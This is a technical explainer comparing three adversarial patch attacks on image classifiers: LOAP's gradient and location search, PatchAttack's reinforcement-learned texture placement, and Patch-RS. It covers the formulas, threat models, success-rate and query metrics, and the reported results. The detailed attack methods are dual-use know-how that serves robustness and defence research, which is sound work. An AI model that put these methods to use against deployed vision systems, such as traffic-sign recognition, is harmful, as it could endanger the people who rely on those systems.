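# Adversarial patch attacks on image classifiers: LOAP, PatchAttack and Patch-RS compared

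## What a patch attack is and how its success is measured

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker overwrites to make an image classifier return the wrong class. The attacker can give these pixels any values. The patch is usually visible, and the rest of the image is unchanged. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with patches that work in any scene and steer the classifier towards a class the attacker chose in advance.

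Three methods for finding such patches date from 2020. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) presents LOAP, which follows the classifier's gradients. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) trains a small agent by trial and reward to place pieces of texture from a library. Patch-RS makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. It is the patch version of *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022), a broader random-search framework that circulated from 2020. The three papers use different patch sizes and measures of success, so their headline percentages need some conversion before they can be compared.

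### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each of its classes. A common input size for ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes in its standard version, is 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, here on a scale from 0 to 1, so an image of this size holds 150,528 numbers. The classifier's prediction is the class with the highest score. The scores often form a probability distribution. For example, a toy classifier with three classes might return 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox, so its prediction is cat.

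An adversarial example is an image that a classifier gets wrong because someone deliberately altered it, though people still recognise it correctly. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 attacks, also define the added noise as small. That fits the pixel-level attacks that dominate the literature, in which the attacker may change every pixel, but each only by a small bounded amount. Rao and colleagues give the example of a limit of ±0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is under 8 steps out of 255 and hard to notice.

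In a patch attack, the attacker may change only a few pixels, grouped in one or a few regions, but may set them to any value between 0 and 1. Mahmood and Rathbun therefore class PatchAttack as a "non-traditional" attack. Sparse pixel attacks also change only a few pixels, but these are scattered over the image. There are also hybrids. *IAP* (2025) describes a patch whose position and colours the attacker chooses to make it hard to see, so the attacker can't set its pixels as freely as in most patch attacks. The "patch-wise attack" in *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) spreads noise over the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so it is not a patch attack despite its name.

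### The formula and the attacker's goal

Both Rao and colleagues and Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, write the attacked image x' as

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The mask m is a grid of zeros and ones, with ones where the patch lies. The content δ holds the patch's colour values. Take a pixel value of 0.4. Outside the patch m is 0, and the formula gives 1 × 0.4 + 0 = 0.4, so nothing changes. Inside the patch m is 1, and if δ is 0.9 there, the result is 0.9, whatever the original value was. (Rao and colleagues call δ an "additive perturbation", which is a little misleading, since their formula overwrites pixels and adds nothing to them.)

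Write f_r(x') for the score of class r and y for the true class. An untargeted attack succeeds when the class with the highest score is anything but y:

argmax_r f_r(x') ≠ y

A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier returns one class t that the attacker fixed in advance:

argmax_r f_r(x') = t

With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any of the 999 wrong answers, while a targeted attack needs the one answer the attacker chose. Croce and colleagues therefore allow targeted attacks a patch of 40 × 40 pixels and 50,000 submitted images in their image-by-image tests, compared with 20 × 20 pixels and 10,000 for untargeted attacks.

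These goals are all-or-nothing, so a search needs a number that can improve before the prediction flips. Rao and colleagues maximise the cross-entropy loss, −log f_y(x'), which grows as the true class loses probability. For untargeted attacks, Croce and colleagues minimise the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. The two measures can rank patches differently. Suppose the true class is cat, and one patch moves the toy classifier to cat 0.40, dog 0.30, fox 0.30, while another moves it to cat 0.45, dog 0.50, fox 0.05. The first patch has the higher cross-entropy (0.92 against 0.80), but the prediction is still cat. The second changes the prediction to dog and has the lower margin (−0.05 against +0.10). A negative margin means the prediction is wrong. For targeted attacks, Croce and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy of the target class.

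### Why position and content call for different searches

A 20 × 20 patch can be placed at 205 × 205 = 42,025 positions in a 224 × 224 image. The patch contains 20 × 20 × 3 = 1,200 numbers, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1.

The patch's content is therefore a continuous choice. The attacker can raise one red value slightly and see the loss change slightly, and with access to the model's weights, can compute the slope for all 1,200 values in a single backward pass. Position is discrete, with nothing between column 50 and column 51, so there is no slope to follow and the attacker has to try candidates and compare them. Croce and colleagues argue that random search suits the choice of position particularly well because it only needs a way to generate valid candidates, whereas gradient methods need a continuous set to move through.

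A patch's position and content also depend on each other, since content that works over the grass at the bottom of a photo may do nothing in the sky. According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), early attacks fixed the patch at a corner or on the object's centre, and later ones searched for position and content together. In LOAP, Rao and colleagues use gradients only for the content; for the position, they shift the patch a couple of pixels and keep the shift if the loss rises. The 2025 paper's description of LOAP as gradient descent on both is therefore imprecise. Current work on object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, also handles position and content separately. The attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) picks a position from a grid and then adjusts the pixels with estimated gradients.

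### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute exact gradients. A score-based black-box attacker can only submit images and read the scores the model returns. Each submitted image is a query. This attacker can still estimate gradients by perturbing the patch slightly in many directions and recording how the scores change, which takes one query per perturbation.

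A label-only attacker (the papers often say "decision-based") sees only the top class. Chen and colleagues point out that the loss then changes only when the predicted label changes. If a patch lowers the score for cat from 0.70 to 0.45 but cat is still the top class, this attacker can't distinguish it from a patch that does nothing.

In a transfer attack, the attacker instead builds the patch on another model, a surrogate, using that model's gradients, and then tries it on the victim. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) optimises a 50 × 50 patch on the vision-language model from which a robot-control model descends, without using the victim's own parameters. Croce and colleagues call a surrogate similar to the victim a more permissive assumption than access to scores, though it is also reasonable to rank transfer as the weakest form of access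 because it needs no queries. A good surrogate is a large advantage, but Chen and colleagues note that building one takes a lot of training data and doesn't guarantee that the patch will carry over.

Whatever access the attacker has, a patch can be made for one image or for many. An image-specific patch has its content, and usually its position, tuned to a single image. A universal patch uses the same δ on many images, including ones not used to make it. The attacker looks for the content with the best average loss over a set of training images and positions, then tests it on new images. Rao and colleagues chose image-specific patches because they are the stronger attack, but acknowledged that universal ones may be more practical in the real world. An image-specific patch must also be optimized again for each image, while a universal patch is optimized only once.

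### Patch area

Patch area is the share of the image's pixels that the patch covers. The sizes that recur in the experiments convert as follows.

| Patch | Image | Pixels covered | Patch area | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 224 × 224 | 400 of 50,176 | 0.8% | Croce and colleagues, untargeted |
| 40 × 40 | 224 × 224 | 1,600 of 50,176 | 3.2% | Croce and colleagues, targeted |
| 50 × 50 | 224 × 224 | 2,500 of 50,176 | 5.0% | Croce and colleagues, universal |
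| 8 × 8 | 32 × 32 | 64 of 1,024 | 6.25% | Rao and colleagues |

The 8 × 8 patch is the smallest in pixels but covers the largest share of its image. Scaled up to a 224 × 224 image, it would measure 56 × 56, nearly eight times the area of the 20 × 20 patch. The success rates in the original LOAP experiments and those for Patch-RS therefore measure rather different attacks.

In PatchAttack, Yang and colleagues' texture attack adds patches one at a time until the classifier fails, so the area covered varies from image to image, unlike with a fixed-size patch. In one configuration, each patch covers 2% of the image and the attack can place up to eight, covering at most 16%. Against ResNet50, a standard network, the patches covered 3.10% of the image on average, or about one and a half patches per image. That average combines easy images that needed one patch with hard ones that needed several.

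### Success rate, robust test error and accuracy under attack

Suppose classifier A labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack then makes it misclassify 60 of those 80 within the attack's budget. Classifier B labels only 50 correctly to begin with, but the same attack makes it misclassify just 10 of them.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without an attack | 80 | 50 |
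| Flipped by the attack | 60 | 10 |
| Success rate | 60/80 = 75% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Robust test error | (20 + 60)/100 = 80% | (50 + 10)/100 = 60% |
| Accuracy under attack | 20/100 = 20% | 40/100 = 40% |

The success rate is the share of images classified correctly without an attack that the classifier gets wrong under attack. Robust test error is the share of all test images that the classifier gets wrong under attack, including those it already got wrong without one. Accuracy under attack is 100% minus robust test error. If e is the error without an attack and s is the success rate, robust test error equals e + (1 − e)s. Classifier B has an error of 50% without an attack, so its robust test error is 60% even though the attack succeeds on only 20% of the images that B classifies correctly without it.

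Accuracy under attack can be converted to a success rate when a paper also reports clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues report that their texture attack lowers ResNet50's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3%, which is a success rate of 72.5/72.8, or 99.6%. Rao and colleagues report robust test error, counting an image as misclassified if any one of 33 restarts of the attack succeeds, so their figure reflects what a persistent attacker can achieve rather than a typical single run. For targeted attacks, Yang and colleagues report the share of images classified as the target class, which is a stricter test than misclassification alone.

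Even after conversion, a success rate means little unless the limits on the attack are also given. Mahmood and Rathbun give an example of two pixel-level attacks on the same network. The first succeeds on 92.2% of images and the second on 100% (98% in the survey's own results table), but only the first had to keep the total change under a cap, so the higher rate does not show that the second attack is better. For patches, the corresponding cap is on area. *STROKE* (2026), which attacks classifiers by covering small parts of the image, compares methods at matched area settings and query limits.

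### Counting queries

A black-box attack is also measured by the number of queries it needs, and the average depends heavily on how failures are counted. Suppose an attack is run on ten images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. It succeeds on six images after 500 queries each and fails on the other four. The mean over its successes is 500 queries. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the mean over all ten images is (6 × 500 + 4 × 10,000)/10 = 4,300.

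A stronger attack might succeed on the same six images with the same number of queries, and on two of the other four with 4,000 queries each. Its mean over successes would be 1,375 queries, nearly three times the weaker attack's, even though its mean over all ten images would be lower, at 3,100. Leaving out failures makes an attack look worse for succeeding on hard images, so Croce and colleagues compute mean and median query counts over all 500 images they attack, including failures. If an attack uses all its allowed queries whenever it fails, and it fails on more than half the images, the median equals the query limit and doesn't show how many queries the successes took.

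Croce and colleagues note in their results that the texture version of PatchAttack (TPA) stops early when its search no longer makes progress, so a failed image may enter the average at well below the query limit. Even when failures are counted, a low mean for TPA can therefore reflect quick failure as much as quick success.

Chen and colleagues count queries differently. Their label-only attack, DevoPatch, starts with a large patch that already works and shrinks it, and they record the query at which the patch reached its smallest size. The attack runs for 10,000 queries per image, and the reported average against a ResNet-152 network is about 1,350. An attacker could identify that query only after the run, because partway through they would not know whether the patch would shrink further.

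## LOAP: gradient search with full access to the model

Rao and colleagues built LOAP to make classifiers more resistant to adversarial patches by training on them. According to a project page on the work, *adversarial patch training*, training against a stronger attack should produce a more robust network. This purpose explains most of the design. The patches are image-specific because that makes the attack stronger, and the attack is untargeted because a defender cares about every wrong answer. The attack can use exact gradients because whoever trains a network has its weights.

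### LaVAN, the model for the content update

LOAP takes its method of changing pixels from an earlier attack, *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018). LaVAN uses a mask to overwrite a square of the image and follows gradients to update the square's pixels. Each step raises the raw score of a chosen target class and lowers that of the class that currently scores highest. Karmon and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a 42 × 42 patch on 299 × 299 images, covering about 2% of the pixels. They placed the patch near the corners to keep it off the main object.

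For patches made for one image and one position, the search stopped when the target class reached 90% confidence or after 10,000 steps. The patch reached that confidence in 79% of the trials and caused some misclassification in 98%. However, these patches could hold pixel values outside the range a real image can contain. Shifting a finished patch by a single pixel also brought the original class back with high confidence.

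To make a patch that still works when moved, Karmon and colleagues picked a random position and a random image from a set of 100 at every step. They made such patches for 14 target classes, this time also with valid pixel values, and pasted them into the bottom right corner of 100 new images. The patches with valid pixel values made the target the top class in 74.1% of cases, but with 90% confidence in only 28.3%.

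LOAP keeps LaVAN's mask, gradient steps and clipping to valid values. It drops the target class, and it adds a search for the position.

### The algorithm

In the notation used above, δ is the patch's content and m the mask that marks its position. LOAP runs as follows:

1. Fill the patch with random values between 0 and 1 and place it at a random position outside the centre of the image.
2. Paste the patch into the image and run the image through the network once (a forward pass) to get the cross-entropy loss, l.
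3. Run a backward pass to find out, for every value in the patch, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every value by a fixed step ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the result to between 0 and 1.
5. Shift the patch by two pixels as a trial, run another forward pass, and keep the shift only if the loss is higher than l.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for T iterations, and return the content and position that gave the highest loss along the way.

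Steps 3 and 4 can be written in one line:

δ ← Clip(δ + ε · m ⊙ sign(∇_δ L), 0, 1)

Here ∇_δ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's values. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero), so all values with nonzero entries move by the same size step. Multiplying by m restricts the update to the pixels inside the patch.

The commands for the published code, listed in the Ecosyste.ms index entry *adversarial-patch-training*, set the attack's step size ε to 0.05. A red value of 0.40 with a negative slope then becomes 0.35, while a value of 0.98 with a positive slope becomes 1.03, which clipping reduces to 1. A value needs 20 steps to cross the whole range, so after ten iterations a patch still depends a good deal on its random start.

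### Moving the patch

Rao and colleagues describe two versions of step 5. In full location optimisation, LOAP tries moving the patch up, down, left and right, and keeps the move that gives the highest loss if that loss exceeds l. In random location optimisation, it tries one direction picked at random.

Suppose the loss in step 2 was 1.20, meaning the network gave the true class a probability of 0.30. LOAP updates the pixels and then tries the four shifts with the updated patch.

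| Patch | Loss | Probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Old position, old content | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Shifted up, new content | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| Shifted down, new content | 1.30 | 0.27 |
| Shifted left, new content | 1.38 | 0.25 |
| Shifted right, new content | 0.95 | 0.39 |

Shifting left or down beats 1.20, and left is better, so full optimisation moves the patch two pixels to the left. Random optimisation would move the patch only if it picked left or down.

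LOAP computes the loss for each trial shift with the new content but compares it with l, the loss from before the pixel update. It can therefore accept a shift when the improvement came from the pixels. Suppose the new content would have reached a loss of 1.45 at the old position. LOAP never computes that number, so it moves the patch left and ends up with 1.38. An extra forward pass per iteration would fix this. The effect is limited, since the next iteration starts from the true loss at the new position and the attack returns the best patch it has found.

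In the published algorithm, LOAP picks the best direction before checking whether the move would take the patch into the forbidden centre. If left is the best direction but leads into the centre, the patch stays where it is, even if moving down would also have raised the loss.

LaVAN's sensitivity to one-pixel shifts suggests that most of these moves come early, while the patch's content is still rough. Once the content fits its position closely, almost any two-pixel shift should lower the loss.

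The position search adds forward passes. Each iteration takes one forward pass without the search, two with random optimisation and five with full optimisation, which explains the paper's computation factors of 2 and 5. But every iteration also includes one backward pass. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, then full optimisation takes the equivalent of 7 forward passes per iteration, compared with 3 without a position search. That is about 2.3 times as much computation, rather than 5 times.

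### Why the patch stays out of the centre

Rao and colleagues used images of 32 × 32 pixels and kept the patch out of the central 10 × 10, where they assume the features that identify the object lie. A patch over the middle of a small photo of a frog might hide the frog, and a wrong answer would then be little evidence of a flaw in the classifier, because a person might get it wrong too. They also observed that without this rule, just covering part of the image significantly reduced accuracy.

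The rule leaves a border 11 pixels wide. An 8 × 8 patch has 625 possible positions in a 32 × 32 image, of which 336 avoid the centre and form a ring around it. The restriction makes LOAP's task harder because the patch can't cover the object's most informative part, but it also leaves very few possible positions.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs

The experiments use ResNet-20, a small network, and two sets of images. CIFAR-10 contains colour photos in 10 classes, such as ships, frogs and cats, and Rao and colleagues attacked the first 1,000 of its test images. GTSRB is a German set of traffic-sign photos with 43 classes, from which they used 1,273 test images. On each set they trained one model normally and another with occlusions, which are patches of random values at random positions. The second model learns to cope with missing parts of the image, but it never sees a patch that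 anyone has optimised. (They also trained models on adversarial patches, the defence for which they had devised the attack.)

The evaluation used four attacks on each model. The first keeps the patch at one position near the top left corner and optimises only its content. The second does the same at a randomly chosen position. The third and fourth start at a random position and use random and full location optimisation, respectively. Each attack ran three times for 1,000 iterations and thirty times for 100 iterations, and an image counts as misclassified if any of these 33 runs succeeded. The table gives the robust test error and, for comparison, the error without an attack, both in %.

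| Model | No attack | Fixed position | Random position | Random location optimisation | Full location optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 9.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, occlusion-trained | 9.1 | 94.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| GTSRB, normal | 2.7 | 12.5 | 95.4 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| GTSRB, occlusion-trained | 2.0 | 6.7 | 69.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the normally trained model fails on practically every image with every position strategy, so these figures are not useful for comparing the strategies. They do show that a normally trained network has little protection against a patch of this size when the attacker has access to its gradients.

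The traffic-sign results are more informative. With the patch near the corner, the normal model's error rises only from 2.7% to 12.5%, a success rate of about 10%. With random positions, the error is 95.4%, which shows that attackers who try only one position can badly underestimate what a patch can do. However, the random-position attack is already a crude position search, because it draws a new position for each of its 33 runs and keeps the best result. The fixed attack also had 33 runs, all at the same place. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gain comes from having many positions to choose from and how much from the chosen corner being a poor one. The corner may well be poor, since a round sign in a square photo leaves the corners to the background.

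LOAP's own position search adds much less on top of that. Full optimisation raises the error from 95.4% to 98.8% for the normal traffic-sign model, and by 10.7 points, from 69.2% to 79.9%, for the occlusion-trained model. Random location optimisation, which tries one random direction per iteration, reaches nearly the same error rates (98.3% and 79.6%) with two forward passes per iteration instead of five, so on this evidence it is the better choice for an attacker.

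Training with random occlusions lowers the error on traffic signs from 98.8% to 79.9%, which is still too high for a car. On CIFAR-10, it makes almost no difference against the full attack.

Universal patches were less effective in the same setting. Rao and colleagues made one on CIFAR-10 for a single target class and placed it at the same randomly chosen position on every image. The normal model's robust test error was 74.8%, compared with 100% for image-specific patches.

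### Iterations, restarts and patch size

The 33 runs add up to 6,000 iterations per image. With full location optimisation, this takes 30,000 forward passes and 6,000 backward passes. An attacker who has a copy of the network can run these privately, so the number affects only computing time, but it would matter a lot to an attacker who had to send every image to someone else's server.

Weak networks take far less effort to attack. Rao and colleagues measured how the random-position attack on CIFAR-10 improves with more iterations, using three restarts each time.

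| Iterations per run | Normal model, robust test error | Occlusion-trained model, robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.9% | 54.7% |
| 25 | 98.9% | 76.1% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 86.6% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 97.5% |

Ten iterations of LOAP are almost enough against the normal model, but they give an error of only 54.7% against the occlusion-trained one. Most of that apparent robustness disappears by 100 iterations, so stopping at ten would make occlusion training look like a better defence than it is.

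More restarts helped too. With 100 iterations per run, going from 3 restarts to 30 raised the occlusion-trained model's error from 93.8% to 99.4%. Thirty runs of 100 iterations also did better than three runs of 1,000 (99.4% against 97.5%), although both total 3,000 iterations. Each restart gives the patch a new position as well as new content, which helped more against this model than further optimizing the same patch. Long runs did better against the models trained on adversarial patches that Rao and colleagues tested this way.

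These figures suggest, as a rough comparison, that the position search is not worth the extra computation against the occlusion-trained model on CIFAR-10. With 50 iterations and three restarts, full location optimisation raised the model's error to 88.9%, compared with 86.6% for random positions, but took 250 forward passes per run. The random-position attack reached 93.8% with 100 iterations, which took only 100 forward passes, and it still needs less computation when backward passes are counted. Rao and colleagues found a similar result for training on CIFAR-10. With 50 forward passes per attack, training on randomly placed patches gave a more robust model than training with the position search. They expected a more efficient search than their greedy one to scale better. The case for LOAP's location step therefore rests mainly on the traffic-sign results, but the paper does not compare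 the attacks there at equal computation.

Rao and colleagues tested different patch sizes against the normal models, with full location optimisation, 50 iterations and three restarts. The error grew with the patch, since a larger patch has more values to optimise and covers more of the image. They chose 8 × 8 because the error on CIFAR-10 levelled off at about that size. This is a sensible choice for a defender who wants to train against a strong attack, but it also means that they ran the main CIFAR-10 comparison at a size where the normal model had almost no accuracy left.

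On GTSRB, the error fell slightly with the 11 × 11 patch. Rao and colleagues suggest this is because such a large patch has little freedom to move. The patch is exactly as wide as the 11-pixel border, so it can only slide along the edge of the image. It has 84 permitted positions, compared with 336 for the 8 × 8 patch.

### Where the patches end up

Rao and colleagues ran full location optimisation 1,000 times from different starts, with ten iterations per run, and drew heatmaps of the final positions to see which positions are vulnerable. One set of heatmaps covers every run, and a second covers only the runs that changed the prediction.

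Nearly every permitted position could produce a misclassification in the normal and occlusion-trained models. In the models trained on adversarial patches, only a few areas worked, and the patch often settled where it didn't change the prediction. Like other greedy searches, this one can stop at a position where the loss is higher than at neighbouring positions but the image is still classified correctly, which is why it uses so many restarts.

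The maps need some caution because ten iterations move a patch by at most 20 pixels, so its final position depends partly on where it started. The finding that nearly every position works fits the CIFAR-10 results much better than the traffic sign results. On CIFAR-10, the corner patch alone brought the error to 99.9%, while on traffic signs it mostly failed.

### Other ways to search for a position, and larger images

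LOAP's closest predecessor is the attack in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019), which chooses the patch's position before its content. The attack slides a plain grey rectangle over the image, fixes it where the loss is highest, and then optimises its content with gradients, because optimising the content at every position would be too slow. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist a few positions (30 for face photos of 224 × 224 pixels) and tries the grey rectangle only there.

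Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, object that the best place for a grey rectangle may not be the best place for the finished patch. LOAP avoids this problem because it tests each shift with the patch's current content. But it tests positions only two pixels away, while the grey-rectangle search covers the whole image, so neither search is inherently better.

Li and Ji's own attack solves the problem of having no gradient between neighbouring pixel columns by allowing positions in between. They train a second network that takes an image and outputs a patch and its coordinates, which can be fractions. A patch at column 50.5 is drawn by blending neighbouring pixels, so a small change in position causes a small change in the image, and gradients can be computed for the position as well as the patch.

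They compared this attack with LaVAN and with Wu and colleagues' grey-rectangle search, but not with LOAP. In untargeted attacks on face photos with 2% of the pixels covered, their attack succeeded on 76.4% of images, the grey-rectangle search on 64.5% and LaVAN on 42.7%. At 10% coverage, the first two both exceeded 99% and LaVAN reached 92.0%. On ImageNet, the success rates were already 96.3%, 94.8% and 89.2%, respectively, with only 1% covered. A good position thus seems to matter most when the patch is small and the task is hard.

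LOAP's results are hard to carry over to ordinary photos because its patch covers a much larger share of the image than the 20 × 20 patch that Croce and colleagues use on ImageNet, and has far fewer possible positions. With shifts of two pixels, LOAP's patch can cross a 32 × 32 image in 12 moves. A 20 × 20 patch needs about 100 to cross a 224 × 224 image and would pass many more places where a greedy search can get stuck.

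LOAP also needs gradients at every iteration. An attacker without the model's weights has to estimate those gradients from queries, as Croce and colleagues did when they adapted LOAP to the black-box setting. The estimation is harder for a 20 × 20 patch, which has more than six times as many values as LOAP's 8 × 8 patch.

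## PatchAttack: learned placement of textures from a library

An attacker who sees only a model's scores must query it to estimate each gradient. PatchAttack does not need the attacked model's gradients. Yang and colleagues prepared a library of textures in advance, so the attack only has to choose a texture and where to place it. A small network learns to make these choices through reinforcement learning. The design is based on an older method that covers parts of an image with plain rectangles.

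### The baseline: grey rectangles placed by sampling

In *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, Fawzi and Frossard (2016) wanted to measure how well classifiers cope with changes that don't affect the right answer, such as a distortion or an object in the way, and to find the changes that cause mistakes. They were not trying to design an attack. In one experiment, they set every pixel inside three rectangles on face photos to zero. Fairly small rectangles could make a face-recognition network name the wrong person, often when one covered the nose.

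Two opposite corners define a rectangle, so three rectangles take 12 numbers. To find good values, Fawzi and Frossard used the Metropolis algorithm, a kind of random walk. At each step, the algorithm shifts the current rectangles by random amounts and compares the old and new versions on this quantity:

(1 − y) · exp(−A/σ²)

Here y is the probability that the network gives the true class, A is the number of covered pixels, and σ sets how heavily a large area counts against a candidate. The walk always moves to a candidate with a higher value, and it moves to one with a lower value with a probability equal to the new value divided by the current one. Suppose the current rectangles leave the correct person's probability at 0.80 and a candidate of the same area leaves it at 0.90. The ratio is 0.10/0.20, so the walk accepts the worse candidate half the time. Accepting worse candidates helps the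 walk leave local optima, which LOAP's position search can escape only by restarting.

(The paper gives σ as 2,000, which makes σ² 4 million. Covering an entire 224 × 224 image would then lower the exponential factor by only about 1%, so the printed value may really be σ².)

Yang and colleagues turned this search into a baseline, the Hastings Patch Attack. It places three grey rectangles of any size and shape, draws 10,000 samples per image and keeps the best one. The rectangles are grey because their pixels are set to zero, which represents an average colour in the normalised images the networks receive.

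### The monochrome attack: a policy that picks coordinates

The Monochrome Patch Attack keeps the three rectangles and replaces the random walk with an agent. The agent is an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, with one further layer on top. It picks the 12 coordinates one after another. At each step it gives a probability to every possible value of the next coordinate, taking into account those it has already picked, and draws one value at random. The attack then pastes in the rectangles, submits the image and computes a reward r from the scores:

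- untargeted: r = ln(1 − y) − A/σ²
- targeted: r = ln y' − A/σ²

Here y' is the probability of the target class. (In the survey *Back in Black*, Mahmood and colleagues give the untargeted reward as ln(y' − y), which would be undefined whenever the true class still leads.)

The untargeted reward is the logarithm of the quantity that the Metropolis walk compares, so in principle the two searches rank rectangles in the same order and differ in how they look for good ones. The logarithm also helps at the start, when the classifier is usually very confident. Lowering the true class's probability y from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles 1 − y and raises the reward by 0.69, whereas the cross-entropy loss that LOAP uses would rise by only 0.01.

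To train the agent, Yang and colleagues minimise

L = −r · ln P

where P stands for the probabilities that the agent gave to the choices it made. The attacker owns the agent and can compute this gradient exactly with respect to the agent's weights. The attacked classifier only has to supply the scores.

The reward is the logarithm of a probability minus a penalty, so it is always negative, and the formula on its own would make the agent less likely to repeat any choice, good or bad. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline from the rewards. Suppose two sets of rectangles, both of negligible area, leave the true class with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. Their rewards are −1.20 and −0.36, which average −0.78. If that average is the baseline, the rewards become −0.42 and +0.42, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat the first set and more likely to repeat the second.

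PatchAttack trains its agent from scratch for every image, so fooling a classifier on earlier images doesn't make the next one easier to attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* accurately describes PatchAttack as learning a policy subject to a query budget. Training the policy for a single image is what uses up that budget.

A second version also lets the agent pick red, green and blue values, making seven choices per rectangle. This reduced the average area needed for untargeted attacks on four networks from 6.67% to 5.37% of the image. Yang and colleagues took the improvement as a reason to give the patches more elaborate content.

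### Why plain patches fail at targeted attacks

Yang and colleagues argue that plain patches fail in targeted attacks because they remove information from an image without adding any. Covering part of a cat with grey removes evidence for "cat", and the lost probability shifts to other classes depending on what remains visible. That is enough for an untargeted attack, in which any wrong class will do, but hiding the cat's face does little to suggest a specific target such as "lionfish".

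With a limit of 50,000 queries, the coloured monochrome attack made ResNet50 return the target class for only 25.9% of images, while covering an average of 18.45% of the image. The Hastings attack succeeded on 23.2% of images but covered an average of 71.54%. A person might not recognise the object either with that much of the image covered, so this hardly counts as a patch attack.

The explanation is a little too strong, since plain patches succeed on about a quarter of the images. A coloured rectangle has edges, corners and a colour, and several together may resemble something, though an attacker can't draw much with three.

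### Building the texture library

The obvious remedy is to let the attacker set every pixel, as LOAP does, but that would bring back the large search. Yang and colleagues instead prepared 30 textures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The idea relies on a tendency of networks trained on ImageNet to go by texture more than by shape. For each class, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the class's training images through VGG19, an older ImageNet classifier, and use Grad-CAM to find the regions that mattered most for the answer. Grad-CAM gives each region a value, here scaled from 0 to 1. Keep the regions above 0.8 and mask out the rest, so that the library contains the texture of lionfish and leaves out the water behind them.
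2. Feed what is left through VGG19 and compute Gram matrices, which summarise its texture, at one layer in each of the first four blocks of the network. Join the four matrices into one long vector per image.
3. Sort the vectors into 30 groups with k-means, a method that puts similar vectors together and represents each group by its average.
4. For each of the 30 averages, start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels by gradient descent for 10,000 steps, until its own Gram matrices match the average.

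The Gram matrix comes from work on style transfer, which repaints a photo in the manner of a given painting. A layer of VGG19 has many channels. Each responds to some pattern and records how strongly the pattern appears at every position. For channels a and b, the matrix holds the sum of their products over all positions p:

G_ab = Σ_p F_a(p) · F_b(p)

Suppose one channel responds to orange and another to thin stripes, and the image has four positions. If both channels give 1, 1, 0, 0, the sum of their products is 2, because the stripes are orange. If stripes instead give 0, 0, 1, 1, the sum is 0. Shuffling the positions in the same way for both channels changes neither result. The matrix therefore records which patterns occur together but not where, so it describes texture with most of the shape removed. The four layers have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, so each image's vector has 348,160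 entries.

The library holds 30,000 images, which took 300 million steps of gradient descent on VGG19 to make. These steps don't count as queries because they don't involve the attacked model. An attacker can reuse the library for any number of images and networks.

Building the library requires knowledge that a purely score-based attacker might not have. Yang and colleagues built it from ImageNet's training images, using a network trained on the same 1,000 classes as the networks they attacked. Someone attacking a classifier with an unfamiliar list of classes would first have to collect images of those classes and obtain a suitable network. TPA, the version of PatchAttack that uses the library, falls between a score-based attack and a transfer attack because it takes its textures from a surrogate network and uses queries to find out which of them work.

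### Five choices in place of 6,000 values

TPA places square patches of a fixed size. For each patch, the agent chooses five values: the patch's row and column in the image, one of the 30 textures, and the row and column where a patch-sized piece is cut from that texture. For a targeted attack, the 30 textures are those of the target class. The paper doesn't explain how an untargeted attack chooses a class.

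A patch covering 4% of a 224 × 224 image measures about 45 × 45 pixels and has 6,075 colour values. A score-based attacker estimating the gradient one value at a time would need more than 6,000 queries per step. With patches of this size, TPA needed 1,137 queries on average to complete an untargeted attack on ResNet50.

Cutting patches from a texture library also allows far fewer possibilities than colouring them freely. A 45 × 45 patch has 180 × 180 = 32,400 possible positions in a 224 × 224 image. If the texture images are the same size, there are also 32,400 places to cut from each. With 30 textures, that makes about 31 billion combinations. With 256 levels per colour value, the number of freely coloured patches at just one position has more than 14,000 digits.

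The agent tries only about a thousand of the 31 billion combinations. The search is probably still manageable because most combinations are near-duplicates. A texture looks much the same all over, so two pieces cut from it should have similar effects. Shifting a patch by a few pixels may also matter less when its content was never tuned to an exact position. The texture and the rough location would then matter most.

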